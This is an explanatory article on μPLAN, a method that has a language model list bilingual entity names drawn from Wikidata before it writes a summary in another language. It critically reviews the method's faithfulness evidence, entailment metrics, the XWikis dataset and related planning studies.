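# μPLAN: entity plans for summarizing a document in another language

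## What problem was μPLAN meant to solve?

Cross-lingual summarization is the task of summarizing a document in a different language, such as writing a Czech summary of an English news article. In μPLAN, a method for this task, a language model first lists the entities (people, places, organizations, concepts) that the summary will mention, then writes the summary. Huot, Maynez and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted the paper, *μPLAN*, in May 2023, and it appeared in March 2024 at EACL, the European conference on computational linguistics. They hoped that the list would keep the summary closer to the document and help with language pairs that the model had not been trained on.

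### Two difficulties

A cross-lingual summarizer has to pick out what matters in a long text, condense it, and express it in another language. It can make mistakes in both summarizing and translating, and these mistakes compound. A system that misreads who won an election will report the wrong winner even if it translates well, and one that garbles a name in translation may build the whole summary around the garbled name.

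Training data is also scarce. Newspapers supply hundreds of thousands of English articles with English summaries, but hardly anyone has a reason to write a Czech summary of an English article. Even datasets built from multilingual websites have few examples for some language pairs. *A Survey on Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of WikiLingua, a dataset of how-to guides with about 113,000 English-to-Spanish pairs but about 7,000 English-to-Czech ones. Researchers commonly create more pairs by taking documents with summaries in the same language and machine-translating the summaries.

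Researchers still machine-translate summaries to make training data. For *Cross-Lingual Abstractive Summarization for Marathi*, Dani and Sathe (2026) had only about 4,400 human-translated Marathi and English examples in their main cross-lingual dataset, too few to train on alone, so they machine-translated the summaries from a Marathi news corpus of about 25,000 articles. To check the quality, they translated 1,667 of the summaries into English and back. The results scored 56 out of 100 against the originals on chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences. Some of the difference is harmless rewording, but some is presumably error, and a model trained on these pairs learns the errors too.

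### Pipelines and the end-to-end alternative

The older approach splits the task into translation and summarization. A translate-first pipeline translates the document and then summarizes the translation. A translate-last pipeline summarizes the document in its own language and then translates the summary. Both can reuse existing systems and don't need cross-lingual training pairs.

Both also pass errors from one step to the next. In a simple translate-first pipeline, the summarizer sees only the translation, so it can't recover what the translator lost. Translate-first is also slow and uses a lot of computation, since the system must translate a whole document to produce a few sentences. Translate-last translates only the summary but needs a good summarizer in the source language, and Wang and colleagues point out that low-resource languages (those with little training data or few language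 tools) have far less data for summarization than for translation. Sometimes no suitable translation system is available. *Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026) aimed to produce French summaries of texts in Kirundi and Pidgin, but could not run translate-first because it found no suitable system for translating them into French.

The end-to-end alternative trains a single multilingual model on documents in one language paired with summaries in another. Given a document d, the model writes the summary s one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it learns the probability p(s | d) directly. This avoids errors from an intermediate translation. But such pairs are scarce, and the model has to learn to select content and translate it at the same time.

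Whether end-to-end training beats the pipelines is disputed. Varab and Hardmeier (2024), in *With Good MT There is No Need For End-to-End*, compared the two on news articles in 39 languages, with all summaries in English. Their results are more mixed than their abstract's claim that translate-first "consistently outperforms" the end-to-end system. On ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with an existing summary, the fine-tuned end-to-end model averaged 31.9 and the better of their two pipelines 29.6. The pipeline won in 16 of the 33 languages it could handle. It scored 39.3 to the end-to-end model's 33.2 on French articles, but 11.9 to 29.7 on Gujarati ones. Its scores correlated with the quality of the available translation (0.41, or 0.75 without two languages that had suspicious quality figures). Translate-first is therefore a serious competitor where translation is good, as it is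 for all four languages in μPLAN's own experiments (English, Czech, French and German).

Large language models have shifted this balance somewhat. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on summarizing English news articles in 24 other languages. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, generally did better with a pipeline. The larger or more multilingual ones mostly did better end to end, though gpt-oss-20b still did better on low-resource languages when it summarized first and then translated. All four models are small by the standards of 2026. In every setting, they summarized worse across languages than within English.

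### Hallucination and faithfulness

An example from Ryu and colleagues shows the kind of error that μPLAN targets. According to the source, a football report, Hibs will face Falkirk in the semi-finals of the Scottish Cup. The model's German summary gets this right, but its Hungarian summary puts the teams in the final, and its Turkish summary puts them in the semi-final of a "Champions Cup".

Hallucination is content in a summary that the source document does not support. Faithfulness is the degree to which the document supports what the summary says. A detail can be true but not faithful, such as the correct year of an election when the article never gives the year.

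Much of the later work on the problem goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). They took 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset, which uses the journalist's own introductory sentence as the reference summary (the existing summary that researchers compare a system's output with). For each article they collected five one-sentence summaries, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. Depending on the system, between 73.1% and 79.3% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination.

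Hallucinations also appeared in 76.9% of the journalists' introductory sentences, which often carry background that the rest of the article leaves out. A model trained on thousands of such sentences learns to add background of its own. Maynez and colleagues separated hallucinations that misrepresent material in the article from those that add outside material, and found that over 90% of the outside material was wrong. Misrepresentation occurred in 17% to 20% of the machine summaries, compared with 7% of the journalists'. These figures come from systems of 2020 and earlier, on a dataset that encourages additions, so they don't indicate how often a current model hallucinates. They did establish that a fluent summary with respectable scores could be unfaithful. Invented names were a conspicuous part of the problem, as when one system changed the name of the politician Zac Goldsmith to "Zac Goldwin".

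### Entity chains

If names are a weak point, one option is to have the model list the names it will use before it writes any sentences. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) did this for summaries in English, and μPLAN is based directly on its method. The model first writes a content plan, which sets out what the summary will cover. The plan is an entity chain, an ordered list of the entities that the summary mentions, including dates and numbers.

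The change is to the training data, and the model's architecture stays as it was. Suppose a reference summary reads "Marta Hale designed the Lenz bridge, which opened in 1931." Software extracts the entities in order and places them in front, so that the text the model must learn to produce becomes roughly:

*Marta Hale | Lenz | 1931*, followed by *Marta Hale designed the Lenz bridge, which opened in 1931.*

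The model now learns p(c | d) · p(s | c, d), where c is the chain. It learns to produce a chain that suits the document, then a summary that suits both. Given a new document, it writes its own chain and then the summary. The expected benefit was a better choice of entities, because a model that chooses names in advance is less influenced by the words it has just written. The summary isn't forced to match the chain, but the model tends to follow it because the two always matched in training.

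Software can also check and edit a written chain. Narayan and colleagues compared each predicted chain with the document, deleted any entity that the document did not contain, and made the model continue from the shortened chain. Separately, they kept only the training examples in which every entity in the reference summary also occurred in the article. This cut XSum's training set from about 204,000 examples to 62,700.

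Human annotators then rated faithfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives their average ratings for 50 articles sampled from the harder of two test sets, the one in which reference summaries mention entities that the articles lack. PEGASUS is the summarization model that the authors built on.

| System | Trained on all data | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, no plan | 3.15 | 3.37 |
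| Entity chain | 3.31 | 3.55 |
| Entity chain, unsupported entities dropped | 3.53 | 3.85 |

The rise from 3.15 with no plan to 3.85 is statistically significant. The plan alone raised the score to 3.31, which is not a significant change, and a version without extra pretraining on plans scored 3.11. On the easier test set, the same comparison went from 4.20 to 4.41, and no difference between any two systems was significant. Narayan and colleagues write that the planning objective "itself does not ensure faithfulness", because a model that trains on noisy summaries will also learn noisy plans. Most of the gain came from the filtering and the dropping, which the chain made easy to carry out.

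*Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) replaced the entity chain with a list of questions and their answers, which also records some of what the summary will say about each entity. The version that planned and wrote one sentence at a time had higher automatic faithfulness scores than the same model without plans on all three of the paper's datasets, by about 2 to 12 points.

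μPLAN returned to the simpler entity chain and took it across languages, naming each entity in both the document's language and the summary's. Huot and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing entities: hallucinations often involve them, and multilingual knowledge bases already record what an entity is called in many languages, so the plan can cross from one language to the other without machine translation. Narayan, who led the 2021 work, is the seventh of eight authors on μPLAN; Huot is the first.

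### The XWikis dataset

Training and testing such a method requires many documents paired with summaries in another language. μPLAN's pairs come from XWikis, a dataset that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2021) built from Wikipedia and described in *Models and Datasets for Cross-Lingual Summarisation*. (Lapata is also the last author on μPLAN.) A Wikipedia article opens with a lead, which gives an overview, and continues with a longer body. Wikipedia also links articles on the same subject across languages. XWikis pairs the body of an article in one language with the lead of the matching article in another. For example, the body of the French *Huile d'olive* is used as a document, and the lead of the English *Olive oil* is its reference summary. The dataset includes only pairs with a body of 250 to 5,000 tokens and a lead of 20 to 400.

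The dataset covers all twelve directions between English, Czech, French and German, with from about 52,000 pairs for Czech to French to about 469,000 for English to French. Documents average roughly 950 tokens and summaries about 60. People wrote both the documents and the summaries, so the dataset avoids the noise of machine translation. But nobody wrote the English lead as a summary of the French body, so it can contain facts that the French body lacks, as a BBC introduction can. The builders note that their procedure would extend to low-resource languages such as Quechua, but the dataset contains none.

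Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also tried translate-first on this data, to produce English summaries. Their stronger end-to-end model scored between 31.8 and 33.7 on ROUGE-L, depending on the source language, and the corresponding pipeline scored between 31.3 and 31.5. The end-to-end model scored higher for every source language, but by only half a point for French.

### What the two scores measure

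ROUGE-L scores a system's summary by comparing it with the reference summary, without using the source document. It finds the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both summaries in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides the length of that sequence by the length of each summary. The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, usually multiplied by 100.

The entailment score compares the summary with the document, not with the reference summary. Huot and colleagues split each summary into sentences, used a classifier to score whether the document supports each one, and averaged the scores. They trained the classifier on XNLI, a multilingual collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, and call the resulting score XNLI too. The classifier can compare an English document with a Czech summary without translating either.

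In the invented bridge example, the document might say that the Lenz bridge opened in 1931 and carries trams over the Orla, and that Marta Hale drew up the plans. The reference summary is the sentence above, "Marta Hale designed the Lenz bridge, which opened in 1931." One system writes, "Marta Hale designed the Lenz bridge, which collapsed in 1931." Nine of its ten words match the reference in order, so its ROUGE-L, counted here in whole words, is an excellent 90. But the document does not support the sentence, and a working classifier should score it near zero. Another system writes, "Trams cross the Orla on a structure that Hale planned." This sentence is entirely faithful, but the longest sequence it shares with the reference is one word, so its ROUGE-L is 10.

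The entailment score tracks faithfulness better than ROUGE does, but only roughly. Maynez and colleagues found that its rank correlation with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness was 0.43, compared with 0.16 for ROUGE-L. They also warned that a system can always pass the entailment test by copying the document's first sentence, and they advised reporting the score alongside another such as ROUGE. Later evidence is mixed. In the question-and-answer study, which used a newer classifier, the correlation with human ratings was 0.77 on another dataset. But in the entity-chain study, on the easier test set, the summaries that annotators rated most faithful had a lower entailment score (0.53) than those of the plain PEGASUS model (0.61).

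## How does μPLAN build and use a plan?

μPLAN has the same training objective as the entity chains of 2021. Huot and colleagues train the model to write a content plan c and then the summary s as one text, so in place of p(s | d) it learns:

p(c; s | d) = p(c | d) · p(s | c, d)

The summary therefore depends on both the document d and the finished plan. The new part is what goes into c.

### From hyperlinks to a bilingual list

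Every training summary needs a plan, and there are more than a million of them. The reference summaries are Wikipedia leads, so Wikipedia's editors have already marked many of the entities by linking them to other articles. In one English lead, for example, a "Southern California mail carrier and amateur horticulturist" is the first person to grow the Hass avocado. Huot and colleagues turn such links into a plan as follows:

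1. They collect the hyperlinks in the reference summary and discard those that lead to pronunciation guides.
2. They look up each link's destination in Wikidata, a multilingual database of entities, to find its ID. "Southern California" is Q844837.
3. They fetch the entity's canonical name, the standard label that Wikidata gives it, in the document's language and in the summary's. For Q844837 the German name is "Südkalifornien".
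4. They join the two names with an ampersand, the document's language first, and string the pairs together in the order of the summary.

If the document is in German, part of the resulting plan is:

*Südkalifornien & Southern California | United States Postal Service & United States Postal Service | Gartenbau & horticulture*

"Mail carrier" has become the United States Postal Service because that is where the link goes. Using canonical names also removes grammatical endings and replaces an entity's aliases with a single name. In examples from the 2023 version of the paper, the English "Lady Diana" becomes "Diana, Princess of Wales" in German, and *I, Robot* becomes *Les Robots* in French, where a word-for-word translation would probably be something like *Moi, robot*.

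Step 3 looks up names in Wikidata, so preparing the plans takes no machine translation, provided that Wikidata has a name for the entity in both languages. But the researchers use this lookup only to prepare the training data. Given a new document, the model writes both names from what it has learned, and can still get one wrong. The paper describes its strategy as "avoiding errors induced by mistranslation altogether", which is true only of the training plans. Huot and colleagues suggest that a later system could insert names from the knowledge base while writing, but they did not test this.

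μPLAN uses names in the plan rather than Wikidata IDs to take advantage of the language model's original training. "Southern California" appeared in many contexts in that training data, and the phrase may well occur in the document. "Q844837" would be an almost arbitrary string whose meaning the model had to learn from the summarization data alone. People can also read and edit a list of names. However, names are less precise than IDs, since two entities can share a name but not an ID.

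About 4.5% of the training examples got no plan. Huot and colleagues explain that XWikis comes from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and their links from a 2023 copy, and some articles had changed too much in between to match up. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, who built XWikis, date their copy to June 2020, which would shorten the gap but still fit the explanation. The share of examples without plans ranged from 2.57% for German to English to 5.21% for English alone, according to the 2023 version of the μPLAN paper. The μPLAN models trained without these examples. Removing them made little difference to the end-to-end baseline, which is the same model without plans. On the English-to-all task, its ROUGE-L rose from 37.40 to 37.56 and its entailment score fell from 42.75 to 41.77.

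### A worked example: Richard Brauer

One of the paper's examples pairs an English article on the mathematician Richard Dagobert Brauer with a Czech reference summary. According to the summary, Brauer was a German mathematician living in the USA who worked mainly in abstract algebra and number theory, and who founded modular representation theory. The plan has five pairs:

| In the Czech summary | In the plan | Difference |
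|---|---|---|
| německý ("German") | German Empire & Německé císařství | An adjective becomes a state |
| matematik | mathematician & matematik | None |
| USA | United States of America & Spojené státy americké | The full name replaces the abbreviation |
| algebry | algebra & algebra | The basic form replaces the genitive |
| teorie čísel | number theory & teorie čísel | None |

The first row is probably correct, even though the entity in the plan differs from the word in the summary. According to MacTutor's *Richard Dagobert Brauer*, Brauer was born in Berlin-Charlottenburg in 1901. Berlin was then the capital of the German Empire, so a Czech editor presumably linked the word "německý" (German) to the article on that state. The model therefore learns to write "Německé císařství" (German Empire) in the plan and "německý" in the summary, and has to infer the connection.

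The plan leaves out modular representation theory, presumably because the Czech lead has no link there. It also leaves out Brauer, the article's subject. The plans in the paper's other two examples of this kind, on the CALET space observatory and the Soviet TKS spacecraft, omit their subjects too. This is probably because a Wikipedia article doesn't normally link to itself, although a diagram in the paper does list the Hass avocado in its own plan. So the plan may not help with the most important name, that of the article's subject. For an article on *Carduus*, a genus of thistles, the reference summary uses the German name *Ringdisteln*. The μPLAN summary uses *Stiele* ("stalks"), and the baseline summary uses *Carduonen*, which is not a real word.

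The plans also lack dates and numbers, because editors seldom link them. The plan for CALET omits its installation in 2015, and the plan for the TKS omits the late 1960s. The 2021 entity chains of Narayan and colleagues included dates and numbers, and also marked which entities belonged to which sentence. The plan for Brauer's three-sentence summary has no such marks.

The plan names entities but doesn't state how they are related. The same five pairs would fit an American mathematician who moved to the German Empire or a German one who moved to America. The model has to rely on the document for everything it writes about the entities. A good plan can help it avoid naming the wrong entity, but does much less to prevent false statements about the right one.

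### Model and training data

All the fine-tuned systems in the paper start from mT5-XL, which has 3.7 billion parameters. mT5, introduced in *mT5* (2020), is a multilingual version of the earlier English model T5 and was pre-trained on web text in 101 languages. Huot and colleagues put codes for the two languages in front of each document and marked the ends of section titles and paragraphs.

The model takes at most 2,048 tokens of input and generates at most 256. XWikis documents can be up to 5,000 tokens long, so the end of the longest ones is presumably cut off. This may hurt the summaries, because Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found that the important content is scattered through the articles rather than concentrated at the start. The plan and the summary also share the 256 output tokens, and a bilingual plan is roughly twice as long as a plan in one language. Since an average plan has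 about six entities and an average summary has about 60 tokens, most examples should fit.

There are two tasks, each with its own mixture of training data. The English-to-all mixture contains English documents with summaries in all four languages, and the all-to-English mixture contains documents in all four languages with English summaries. Both include English summaries of English documents.

| Other language | English-to-all | All-to-English |
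|---|---|---|
| None (English to English) | 624,178 | 624,178 |
| Czech | 134,996 | 48,519 |
| German | 409,012 | 344,438 |
| French | 451,964 | 283,182 |
| Total | 1,620,150 | 1,300,317 |

The paper focuses mainly on English-to-all summarization, which would make a large amount of English material available to readers of other languages. It is also the harder task because one model has to write fluently in four languages.

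Huot and colleagues trained each model for up to 80,000 steps with 128 examples per step, enough for about six passes through the English-to-all data. Every 1,000 steps, they tested the model on 250 validation examples per language pair, and they kept the version with the best average ROUGE-L. This score measures overlap with the reference summaries, so they did not use faithfulness to choose the models.

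### Which features of the plan matter?

Huot and colleagues trained several variants on the English-to-all task, changing one feature of the plans each time. The last column of the table, plan F1, measures how closely the model's plan matches the gold plan, which is extracted from the reference summary. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's entities that are in the gold plan and the share of the gold entities that are in the model's plan.

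| Plans used in training | ROUGE-L | Entailment | Plan F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in both languages (default) | 38.30 | 47.39 | 0.40 |
| Names in the document's language only | 38.14 | 47.72 | 0.41 |
| Names in the summary's language only | 37.97 | 47.37 | 0.40 |
| Length of the gold plan supplied | 37.09 | 45.71 | 0.37 |
| Entities shuffled | 38.01 | 46.25 | 0.40 |
| 20% of entities dropped | 38.34 | 47.46 | 0.33 |
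| 30% of entities dropped | 38.17 | 46.55 | 0.30 |

The model's plans are better than an F1 of 0.40 suggests. In one example, apparently about a Dutch fort in Indonesia, the model planned to mention *Dutch, fortification, Banda Neira, Maluku Islands, Netherlands* and *Dutch East Indies*. The gold plan was *Banda Neira, Banda Islands, Maluku Islands, Indonesia, Maluku* and *nutmeg*. The plans share only two of their six entities, for an F1 of 0.33, but the model's plan is still a sensible outline for a summary. The gold plan contains only the entities linked in one Wikipedia lead, some of which may not appear in the document.

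Naming each entity in both languages seems reasonable because the English name connects the plan to the English document and the Czech name is ready for use in the Czech summary. According to the 2023 version, the two names stand side by side because the model writes from left to right, and listing all the English names before the Czech ones would put each name far from its translation.

Huot and colleagues conclude that bilingual plans are best, but the evidence is weak. Bilingual plans lead the two alternatives by 0.16 and 0.33 points on ROUGE-L, but plans in the document's language alone score 0.33 higher on entailment. The paper reports no significance tests for these variants. The variant with a fifth of its entities missing scored slightly above the default on both measures, and since missing information is unlikely to help, differences of that size are presumably due to chance. The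 averages may also understate any real effect, because a quarter of each score comes from English summaries of English documents, where the choice of plan language should hardly matter.

Supplying the length of the gold plan during training had the largest effect in the table, lowering ROUGE-L by 1.21 points and entailment by 1.68. This variant scores below the baseline without plans on ROUGE-L (37.56) but still well above it on entailment (41.77). The paper calls the scores "slightly lower" and doesn't explain the drop.

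**Order.** Shuffling the entities lowered ROUGE-L by 0.29 points and entailment by 1.14. From this result, the authors concluded in the May 2023 version of the paper that entity order matters for planning the summary, but in the 2024 version that it "does not matter much".

Only the F1 scores changed between the 2023 and 2024 versions. The 2023 version used an order-sensitive measure, on which shuffling cut the score from 0.27 to 0.17. A shuffled plan would lose points on such a measure even if the summaries were just as good, so the drop was weak evidence that order matters. In the 2024 version, the shuffled and unshuffled plans both score 0.40. The later conclusion is better supported, although shuffling lowers entailment more than dropping 30% of the entities does, and that loss may be real. The paper still describes the plan as capturing the order in which the summary should present its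 content, but on these results most of the plan's benefit comes from which entities it names, not their order.

**Missing entities.** Most documents outside Wikipedia have no links to Wikidata, so software would have to identify their entities and would miss some. Dropping entities at random imitates this problem. With 30% of the entities dropped, ROUGE-L fell by 0.13 points and entailment by 0.84. Huot and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method tolerates some noise of this kind. But entity-linking software also makes wrong links, such as confusing the country of Georgia with the American state. A wrong link would put the wrong name into the plan in both languages, and none of the tested variants included such errors.

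Replacing the model's own plan with the gold plan raised ROUGE-L by about ten points. The choice of entities evidently has a large influence on the summary, even though the format and order of the list have little.

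## Are the summaries more faithful to the source?

μPLAN's summaries seem modestly more faithful when the document is in English. They get higher entailment scores than summaries from the same model trained without plans, and human raters judged them accurate somewhat more often. When the summary is in English, μPLAN still scores higher on entailment than the model without plans, but lower than both translation pipelines.

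The table shows the average scores that Huot and colleagues report. Each average covers three cross-lingual pairs and English summaries of English documents.

| System | ROUGE-L, from English | Entailment, from English | ROUGE-L, into English | Entailment, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-first | 37.42 | 42.32 | 30.53 | 48.88 |
| Translate-last | 30.93 | 40.84 | 32.80 | 44.71 |
| End-to-end baseline | 37.56 | 41.77 | 33.92 | 37.43 |
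| μPLAN | 38.30 | 47.39 | 34.36 | 43.00 |

### From English

When the source documents are in English, μPLAN scores highest in every language on both entailment and ROUGE-L. It beats the end-to-end baseline by an average of 5.62 points on entailment and 0.74 on ROUGE-L, but the gains are uneven.

French accounts for over half of the entailment gain. The score for French summaries rose by 11.89 points, from 40.83 to 52.72, compared with 4.06 for German, 3.91 for Czech and 2.62 for English. Without French, the average gain would be 3.53 points. Huot and colleagues don't explain why French gained about three times as much as German.

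Two-thirds of the total ROUGE-L gain came from English summaries of English documents, which improved by 1.96 points. The gains were 0.44 for Czech, 0.36 for German and 0.21 for French. When the document and summary were in different languages, the plan hardly changed how closely the summaries matched the references, but it did make the classifier more likely to label them as supported.

### Into English

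μPLAN's entailment lead over the baseline is almost the same in this direction, at 5.57 points. But translate-first is 5.88 points ahead of μPLAN, and translate-last 1.71. The paper nevertheless states that μPLAN "consistently outperforms" the pipelines on both measures and both tasks. It then acknowledges the translate-first result, but not the translate-last one.

Huot and colleagues suggest two reasons why translate-first might score too high. Machine translation tends to drop information, which they think biases the score upwards. The classifier's task was also easier, because it compared an English summary with a document translated into English, the most common language in its training data.

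An appendix to the paper allows a rough test of the second reason. The researchers translated the documents into English and rescored the baseline's English summaries against them, using a classifier trained on English. The scores rose by about 5 points for each of the three other languages. μPLAN trails translate-first by 4.04 points on German documents and 2.29 on French ones, so a rise of that size would close both gaps, but not the much larger one for Czech.

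Five points is probably an overestimate, however. Scores for English documents also rose by 4.86 points, even though these needed no translation, so much of the rise seems to come from the change of classifier. The researchers also tried keeping the multilingual classifier and translating the summaries into the document's language. That added 3.2 to 3.5 points, enough to close the French gap but not quite the German one. They rescored only the baseline's summaries, so μPLAN's scores might not rise by the same amount.

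Neither reason obviously explains the results for English summaries of English documents, where no system has to translate anything and the classifier always compares English with English. Translate-first still scores 63.29 and translate-last 66.46, compared with 60.71 for μPLAN and 51.79 for the baseline. The pipelines' summarizers may have benefited from their different training data, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

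### How much of the "state of the art" is due to the plan?

The paper also claims state-of-the-art performance. For summaries in English, it compares μPLAN's average ROUGE-L of 34.36 with the 32.76 of Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's 2021 system. But the paper's end-to-end baseline, which has no plan, scores 33.92. If the scores are comparable, the plan contributed 0.44 points of the 1.60-point improvement, and the other 1.16 came from differences between the two end-to-end systems. The newer one starts from a larger model, mT5-XL instead of mBART50. It also receives more of each document than the 2021 system, which received only about 600 tokens of selected paragraphs.

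Huot and colleagues also prompted PaLM 2, a much larger Google model from 2023, with one example document and its summary, but no plan. When summarizing English documents, it averaged 34.44 on ROUGE-L and 33.71 on entailment, well below even the baseline, and it often wrote in English when asked for Czech. This result favors fine-tuning over one-example prompting for models of that time, but is a poor guide to how current models would compare.

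### What human raters found

Huot and colleagues recruited 178 native speakers to compare summaries of English documents, using 100 summaries each for Czech, German and French. A bilingual rater read the English document and two summaries, answered three yes-or-no questions about each summary, then rated which was better on a seven-point scale. The table compares μPLAN with the end-to-end baseline, with results as percentages of the comparisons.

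| Question | μPLAN wins | μPLAN loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 6.3 | 7.0 | 86.7 |
| Accuracy | 13.3 | 7.0 | 79.7 |
| Informativeness | 20.0 | 11.7 | 68.3 |
| Overall preference | 41.0 | 24.7 | 34.3 |

The differences in accuracy and informativeness are statistically significant. They are the best evidence that the gain in faithfulness is real, because they don't depend on a classifier.

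The gain is small, though. For accuracy, raters judged whether *all* the information in a summary came from the article. A win presumably means that μPLAN's summary passed and the baseline's failed. If so, μPLAN produced fully accurate summaries 6.3 percentage points more often. A tie means that both passed or both failed. The paper doesn't give the pass rates, so the 79.7% of pairs that tied could include many in which both summaries contained errors. Raters also saw a bigger difference in informativeness than in accuracy, so they may have preferred μPLAN overall more because its summaries were fuller than because they were more faithful.

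The study didn't include the translation pipelines or summaries written in English, so it can't show whether translate-first is really more faithful than μPLAN in the direction where translate-first scores higher.

Raters also compared μPLAN with the reference summaries and found no significant difference on any question. On accuracy, μPLAN won 15.7% of the comparisons and lost 13.6%. Matching the human-written references is a modest achievement in this dataset. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata built XWikis, they asked three bilingual judges per language pair to check 20 reference summaries sentence by sentence. The judges found support in the document for 77.4% of the sentences for French documents, 66.2% for German and 60.5% for Czech. These summaries were all in English, so the rates could differ for the summaries in μPLAN's human study, but the dataset pairs leads with bodies in the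 same way in both directions.

One pair of outputs shows that a summary can be more informative without being accurate. The source is the English Wikipedia article on the Hill of Tara, which is in County Meath, northwest of Dublin. The baseline's one-sentence French summary places the hill in County Dublin. μPLAN's summary places it east of Dublin, but adds that it was once the seat of the kings of Ireland and, in Irish mythology, the capital of the Tuatha Dé Danann. If both summaries are judged inaccurate, they tie on accuracy, even though μPLAN's could easily win on informativeness. An entity list can't prevent such location errors, since "Dublin" may well belong in the plan.

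### What happens when the plan is perfect?

In the oracle experiment, Huot and colleagues started the model's output with the gold plan and had the model write the summary from there. ROUGE-L rose from 38.30 to 48.28, but entailment fell from 47.39 to 40.83, slightly below the baseline without plans. The same happened when the plans were in only one language.

This is probably because gold plans can include entities that appear in the Wikipedia lead but not in the document. In the invented bridge example, suppose the lead links to Vienna, where Marta Hale studied, but the document never mentions the city. With Vienna in the plan, the model will tend to include it in the summary and will have to guess how it relates to Hale. This makes the summary more similar to the reference but less supported by the document.

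This suggests that a summary follows its plan even where the document does not support it. The experiment doesn't fully prove this, because the classifier might also give lower scores to detailed sentences in general. Huot and colleagues did not separate the gold entities that appear in the document from those that don't. They call the experiment an upper bound on μPLAN's performance, but that can only apply to ROUGE-L. Training a model to predict these gold plans more accurately could make its summaries less faithful.

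Removing unsupported entities from the plan before the model writes the summary might help. This step, together with filtering the training data, produced most of the improvement in the English entity-chain study of 2021. Huot and colleagues mention that filtering the plan is possible but don't report testing it. The bilingual plan should make it feasible, since software could search the document for each entity's name in the document's language. The search would need to allow for different wording, or the software would delete "United States Postal Service" from the plan for an article that mentions only a mail carrier.

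Another option is to deal with the unsupported sentences in the training data. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation*, did this on XWikis without using plans. They used a classifier to label unsupported sentences in the reference summaries, then trained a summarizer to make such sentences less likely. For English summaries of French documents, their automatic faithfulness score rose from 38.14 to 47.49, with no loss in ROUGE-L. Human ratings of 20 summaries rose from 2.10 to 2.96 out of 4, although the raters agreed only weakly. The automatic score rose less for German, Czech and Chinese documents, by about 3 to 5 points. The model and the faithfulness measure differ from μPLAN's, so these figures don't show which method works better, but they do show that summaries from this dataset can be made more faithful without planning.

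### Does planning help elsewhere?

Later studies of planning in English disagree. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) found no benefit. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a model about the size of mT5-XL, to summarize short stories and television transcripts. Their plans consisted of questions and answers, a list of the main events, or both. Two of the researchers read five of the stories, broke each summary into small factual claims, and checked every claim against the story.

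The table gives their results for models that write the plan and the summary as one text, as μPLAN does. Coverage is the share of the story's main events that the summary includes.

| Plan | Claims supported (%) | Coverage (%) | Plan points used in summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 46.8 | – |
| Questions and answers | 68.0 | 36.8 | 70.0 |
| Events | 74.1 | 43.2 | 91.7 |
| Events, with questions and answers | 71.3 | 37.7 | 97.8 |
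| Events, plan supplied by Claude | 84.6 | 74.2 | 87.8 |

None of the models that wrote their own plans this way beat the model without a plan. The summaries mostly followed their plans, but the plans contained hallucinations about as often as the summaries did. Models that learned planning and summarizing as separate tasks did slightly better, with 74% to 78% of claims supported, but Grenander and colleagues don't consider this a real improvement over 75%.

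The last row resembles μPLAN's oracle experiment, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those plans from human reference summaries, but here the better plans made the summaries *more* faithful. This may be because the people who wrote these references were summarizing the story, so their summaries, unlike the leads in XWikis, contain little that the source lacks. In both experiments the model follows the plan it receives, so the summary's faithfulness depends on whether the document supports that plan.

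Five stories are too few to establish small differences, and the study differs from μPLAN's in important ways. Its stories average over 7,600 tokens, and the dataset has only 50 training documents. Some plans were so long that they left too little room for the summary, a problem that is less likely with a list of about six entities. The study gives reason not to assume that plans are accurate, but it doesn't directly test entity chains across languages.

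Planning did help in *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to summarize scientific papers for the general public, using plans made of questions that the summary's explanations should answer. Writing such a plan before the summary raised an automatic consistency score on three English datasets, from 64.1 to 72.3, 58.3 to 61.3 and 60.0 to 62.3. A version with a separate planning model scored about the same. Human raters also judged that version more faithful than the model without plans, in a study of 15 papers with three raters for each summary. So plans can help outside Wikipedia, but these plans, too, are very different from lists of entities.

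### How reliable is the entailment score?

Most of the evidence for μPLAN's faithfulness comes from the entailment classifier, so the classifier's errors matter. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini tested several ways of using such a classifier on 238 XWikis reference sentences that people had already judged. They measured how often each method scored a supported sentence higher than an unsupported one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The method closest to μPLAN's, which compares each sentence with the whole document, averaged 64.9%, with 61.9% on French documents and 72.9% on German ones. The best method, which first picks out the most relevant sentences in the document, averaged 77.8%.

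Document length seems to be a bigger problem for this classifier than the mixture of languages. In a test that didn't include Czech, it was right 81% to 87% of the time on pairs of short texts, whether or not the two texts were in the same language. Huot and colleagues used a larger classifier, which may be more accurate, and Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini tested only summaries in English. Still, 65% is a weak basis for judging any individual summary.

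Automatic scores can also contradict human judgments of faithfulness. In the study by Grenander and colleagues, the model with question-and-answer plans beat the model without plans by 4 points on AlignScore, another entailment-based measure, but its summaries had the lowest share of supported claims in the human check. Supplying Claude's plans raised that share by 10 points but lowered AlignScore by 2. The human check covered only five of the stories, which may account for some of the conflict. Liu and colleagues found that human-written summaries got the lowest consistency scores on one dataset, although raters judged them the most faithful. Those summaries often add background from outside the paper, which the automatic measure counts as unsupported.

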